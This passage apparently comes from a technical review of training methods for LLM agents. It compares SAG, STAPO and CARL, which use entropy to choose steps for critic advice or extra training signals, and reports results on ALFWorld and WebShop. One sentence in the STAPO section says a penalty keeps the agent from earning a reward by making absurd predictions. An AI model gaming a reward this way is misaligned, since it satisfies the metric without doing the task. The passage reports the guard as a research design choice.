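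On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, SAG with a 7-billion-parameter model solved 78.3% of 134 tasks. Calling the critic at every step solved only 62.0% and used five times as many tokens. The critic was the same model with a different prompt, so its advice could be wrong. The exact form of the rule mattered little; without the entropy term, success fell to 77.6%, or by about one task. The main ablation didn't test calling the critic equally often at random steps, so it shows that occasional advice works better than constant advice, but not how much the choice of steps contributed.

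SAG does eventually train the critic's advice into the agent's weights. After every ten successful runs, it fine-tunes the agent to imitate the actions in its successful runs, including those the critic suggested. During training, critic calls fell from 2.85 to 1.10 per task while the success rate rose. The same training without a critic reached a success rate of only 33.0%. Because SAG imitates selected runs instead of using a policy gradient, a rare action that the critic suggested counts as much as a common one. SAG also depends on the environment to report success.

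Uncertainty may be a poorer guide in other tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested five models on long research tasks and found that measures of uncertainty predicted failure poorly until a run was 80–90% complete, partly because agents often changed direction. This doesn't contradict the SAG findings, because SAG uses uncertainty to find a doubtful step, not to predict the final result.

### Choosing steps for gradient updates

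Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *STAPO*, select steps within on-policy RL, without any human or expert feedback. They want to find steps where the agent has lost track of its goal and history. High entropy alone is a poor sign of this, because some states simply offer many reasonable actions. STAPO therefore compares each step only with other visits to the same state in the batch:

normalized entropy = (entropy of this step − average for the state) / standard deviation for the state

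This differs from SAG's measure of the same name. Suppose eight runs visit a state, seven with an entropy of 1.0 and one with 1.8. The last run gets a score of 2.6. In another state, all eight runs have an entropy of 2.0, so each scores 0, although ranking by raw entropy would place them above the run with 1.8. STAPO flags steps whose scores are unusually high or low for the batch.

Every step still receives the normal RL update. At the flagged steps, STAPO also rewards actions that depend on the goal and history. It measures this dependence by how much the agent's predictions change when both are removed from the prompt. A penalty stops the agent from earning this reward by making absurd predictions when the goal and history are missing.

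With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, STAPO solved 92.2% of ALFWorld tasks, against 86.7% for the same kind of RL without the extra terms. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it scored 69.0% against 65.0%. When Qi and colleagues selected steps by raw entropy instead, the scores were 89.6% and 67.2%, so roughly half the gain came from using STAPO's measure rather than raw entropy. This is direct evidence that the choice of steps can matter to an on-policy learner, but STAPO selects steps to apply an extra training signal, not to collect labels.

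CARL, the method that Shen and colleagues built on their measurements, also leaves unimportant steps out of the update. It starts extra runs from states where the agent's choice of action is most uncertain and trains only on the actions taken there. It achieved higher accuracy than standard training while updating on 72% fewer actions. In their data, the states that mattered most had higher entropy on average, which partly supports using raw entropy to choose states.

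Both methods learn from rewards that a program can calculate. If only people could judge the results, measuring the importance of 30 states directly, with eight continuations from each, would take 240 human judgments of finished runs. Normalized entropy needs no judgments, so a project could use it to decide which steps to show a person. But it works only if several runs in a batch visit the same state. If the agent reaches a state only once, STAPO has nothing to compare the step with, so normalized entropy is no better than raw entropy.
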